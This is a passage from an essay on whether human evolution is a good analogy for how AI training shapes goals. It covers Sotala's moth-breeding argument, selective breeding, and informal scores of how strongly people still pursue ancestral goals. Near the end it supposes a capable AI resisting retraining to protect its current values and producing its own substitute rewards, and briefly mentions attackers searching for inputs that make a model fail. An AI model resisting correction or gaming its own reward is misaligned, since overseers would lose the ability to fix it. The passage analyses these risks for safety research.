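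Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target of selection. He imagines breeding 100 moths for light colour. All the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells, the gene for light colour goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, while the gene for dark colour goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to call fitness the target. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder favoured light colour. Selection similarly favoured people who wanted to have sex, have children and look after them, and most people still want all three. Since a developer can keep rewarding the same thing, Sotala expects AI systems to stay closer to their training than people did.

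The weakness in this argument is that a stable drive can produce very different behaviour. Curiosity and fear of disease do not determine how people act on them, so for most of history they led to prayers and herbal remedies, and then within two centuries to the eradication of smallpox. People welcomed that change, but a developer could not count on welcoming a similar change in an AI's behaviour, even if its drives had stayed the same.

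### Positions in between

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist compares AI training to selective breeding, which is a better analogy than evolution. Breeders wanted loyal dogs and meaty livestock, and they got them. The pessimist replies that experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate each other's larvae, and that breeders who chose the hens that laid most in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The optimist accepts both examples and concludes that whether training for a trait produces it depends on the trait and on how carefully one trains. They end up disagreeing about how exact an AI's values have to be. If a rough approximation of human values is good enough, steady progress is encouraging, but if nearly every detail matters, a slightly better approximation barely helps.

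Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also takes a middle position. He accepts that many human drives have carried over from our ancestors, but he thinks it is fair to call modern life wildly different from anything evolution could have led one to expect. He prefers to compare an AI's training with a single human lifetime, with the developer's reward function in place of innate drives. This comparison avoids Pope's objection about new brains, but the worry about sucralose still applies, because a person can spend a lifetime finding new ways to satisfy an innate drive.

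### Reasons for hope

If most human failures need an exploiter, novelty alone is a weaker threat, and an AI that meets unfamiliar situations might cope reasonably well. In an essay that offers some informal support for this, the blogger dynomight scores modern people out of ten on how strongly they still pursue seven goals that helped our ancestors reproduce. Status gets 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average across all seven is 8.2. These scores are guesses, but it is hard to argue that people have lost interest in status or food.

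Developers can also correct failures much faster than natural selection can. A developer who finds that a model fails in a new situation can add examples of that situation to the training data and release a better version within weeks. Developers can also remove an incentive to exploit users, for example by not training a chatbot on the ratings of users who like flattery.

However, the largest departure from fitness, low fertility, happened with little help from exploiters. Fitness is the more relevant measure for this question because a developer's training shapes what an AI pursues, much as natural selection shaped what humans pursue. Low fertility corresponds to an AI that competently pursues something other than what its developer intended, while regretted scrolling corresponds to an AI with acceptable goals that somebody has manipulated. Evidence that exploitation causes most regret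 therefore suggests that keeping exploiters away would help with the second danger, but it is much less reassuring about the first.

### Reasons for concern

Attackers can search a deployed AI system for weaknesses more thoroughly than they can search any person, because they can restart a chatbot as often as its owner allows. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake on one unusual input in 100,000. An ordinary user may never see the mistake, but an attacker who tries 100,000 such inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it until the developer fixes the problem. Copies of a model also share their weaknesses, whereas an advertisement that fascinates one person may bore another.

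A capable AI might also create supernormal stimuli for itself, without an adversary. The maze agent from the first section had learned to run to red things. If it could open a tin of red paint, it could paint things red instead of waiting for somebody to tempt it with red objects. People did much the same when they developed sweeteners and contraception. Filtering out hostile inputs would not stop an AI from doing this.

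Retraining would help only if the developer noticed the problem and the AI allowed the correction. Most people would refuse a pill that made them care only about how many descendants they have, because they would judge it by their current values. As in the coffee robot example, a capable AI could have a similar motive to avoid retraining.

Pope sees a related risk in AI systems that choose and refine their own training data, although he thinks it is manageable. Each round could shift a model's values slightly, and the altered model would then choose the data for the next round. dynomight worries about interactions among many systems. If AI agents learn from each other's messages, the ideas that encourage agents to copy and spread them will become common, whatever the developers intended. Nobody would be running this selection process, which would resemble the natural selection that produced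 the cuckoo.

One commenter on dynomight's essay is somewhat reassured that people refuse some substitutes. Most would happily eat calorie-free sweets that tasted the same, the commenter argues, but would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. The appeal of AI companions suggests that this resistance has limits. Still, a parent who wants their child to be well has a reason to reject the pill, unlike someone who wants only the feeling. Developers could look for the same difference in an AI by running a controlled test in which it could easily produce the signs of success without succeeding, and seeing whether it does.
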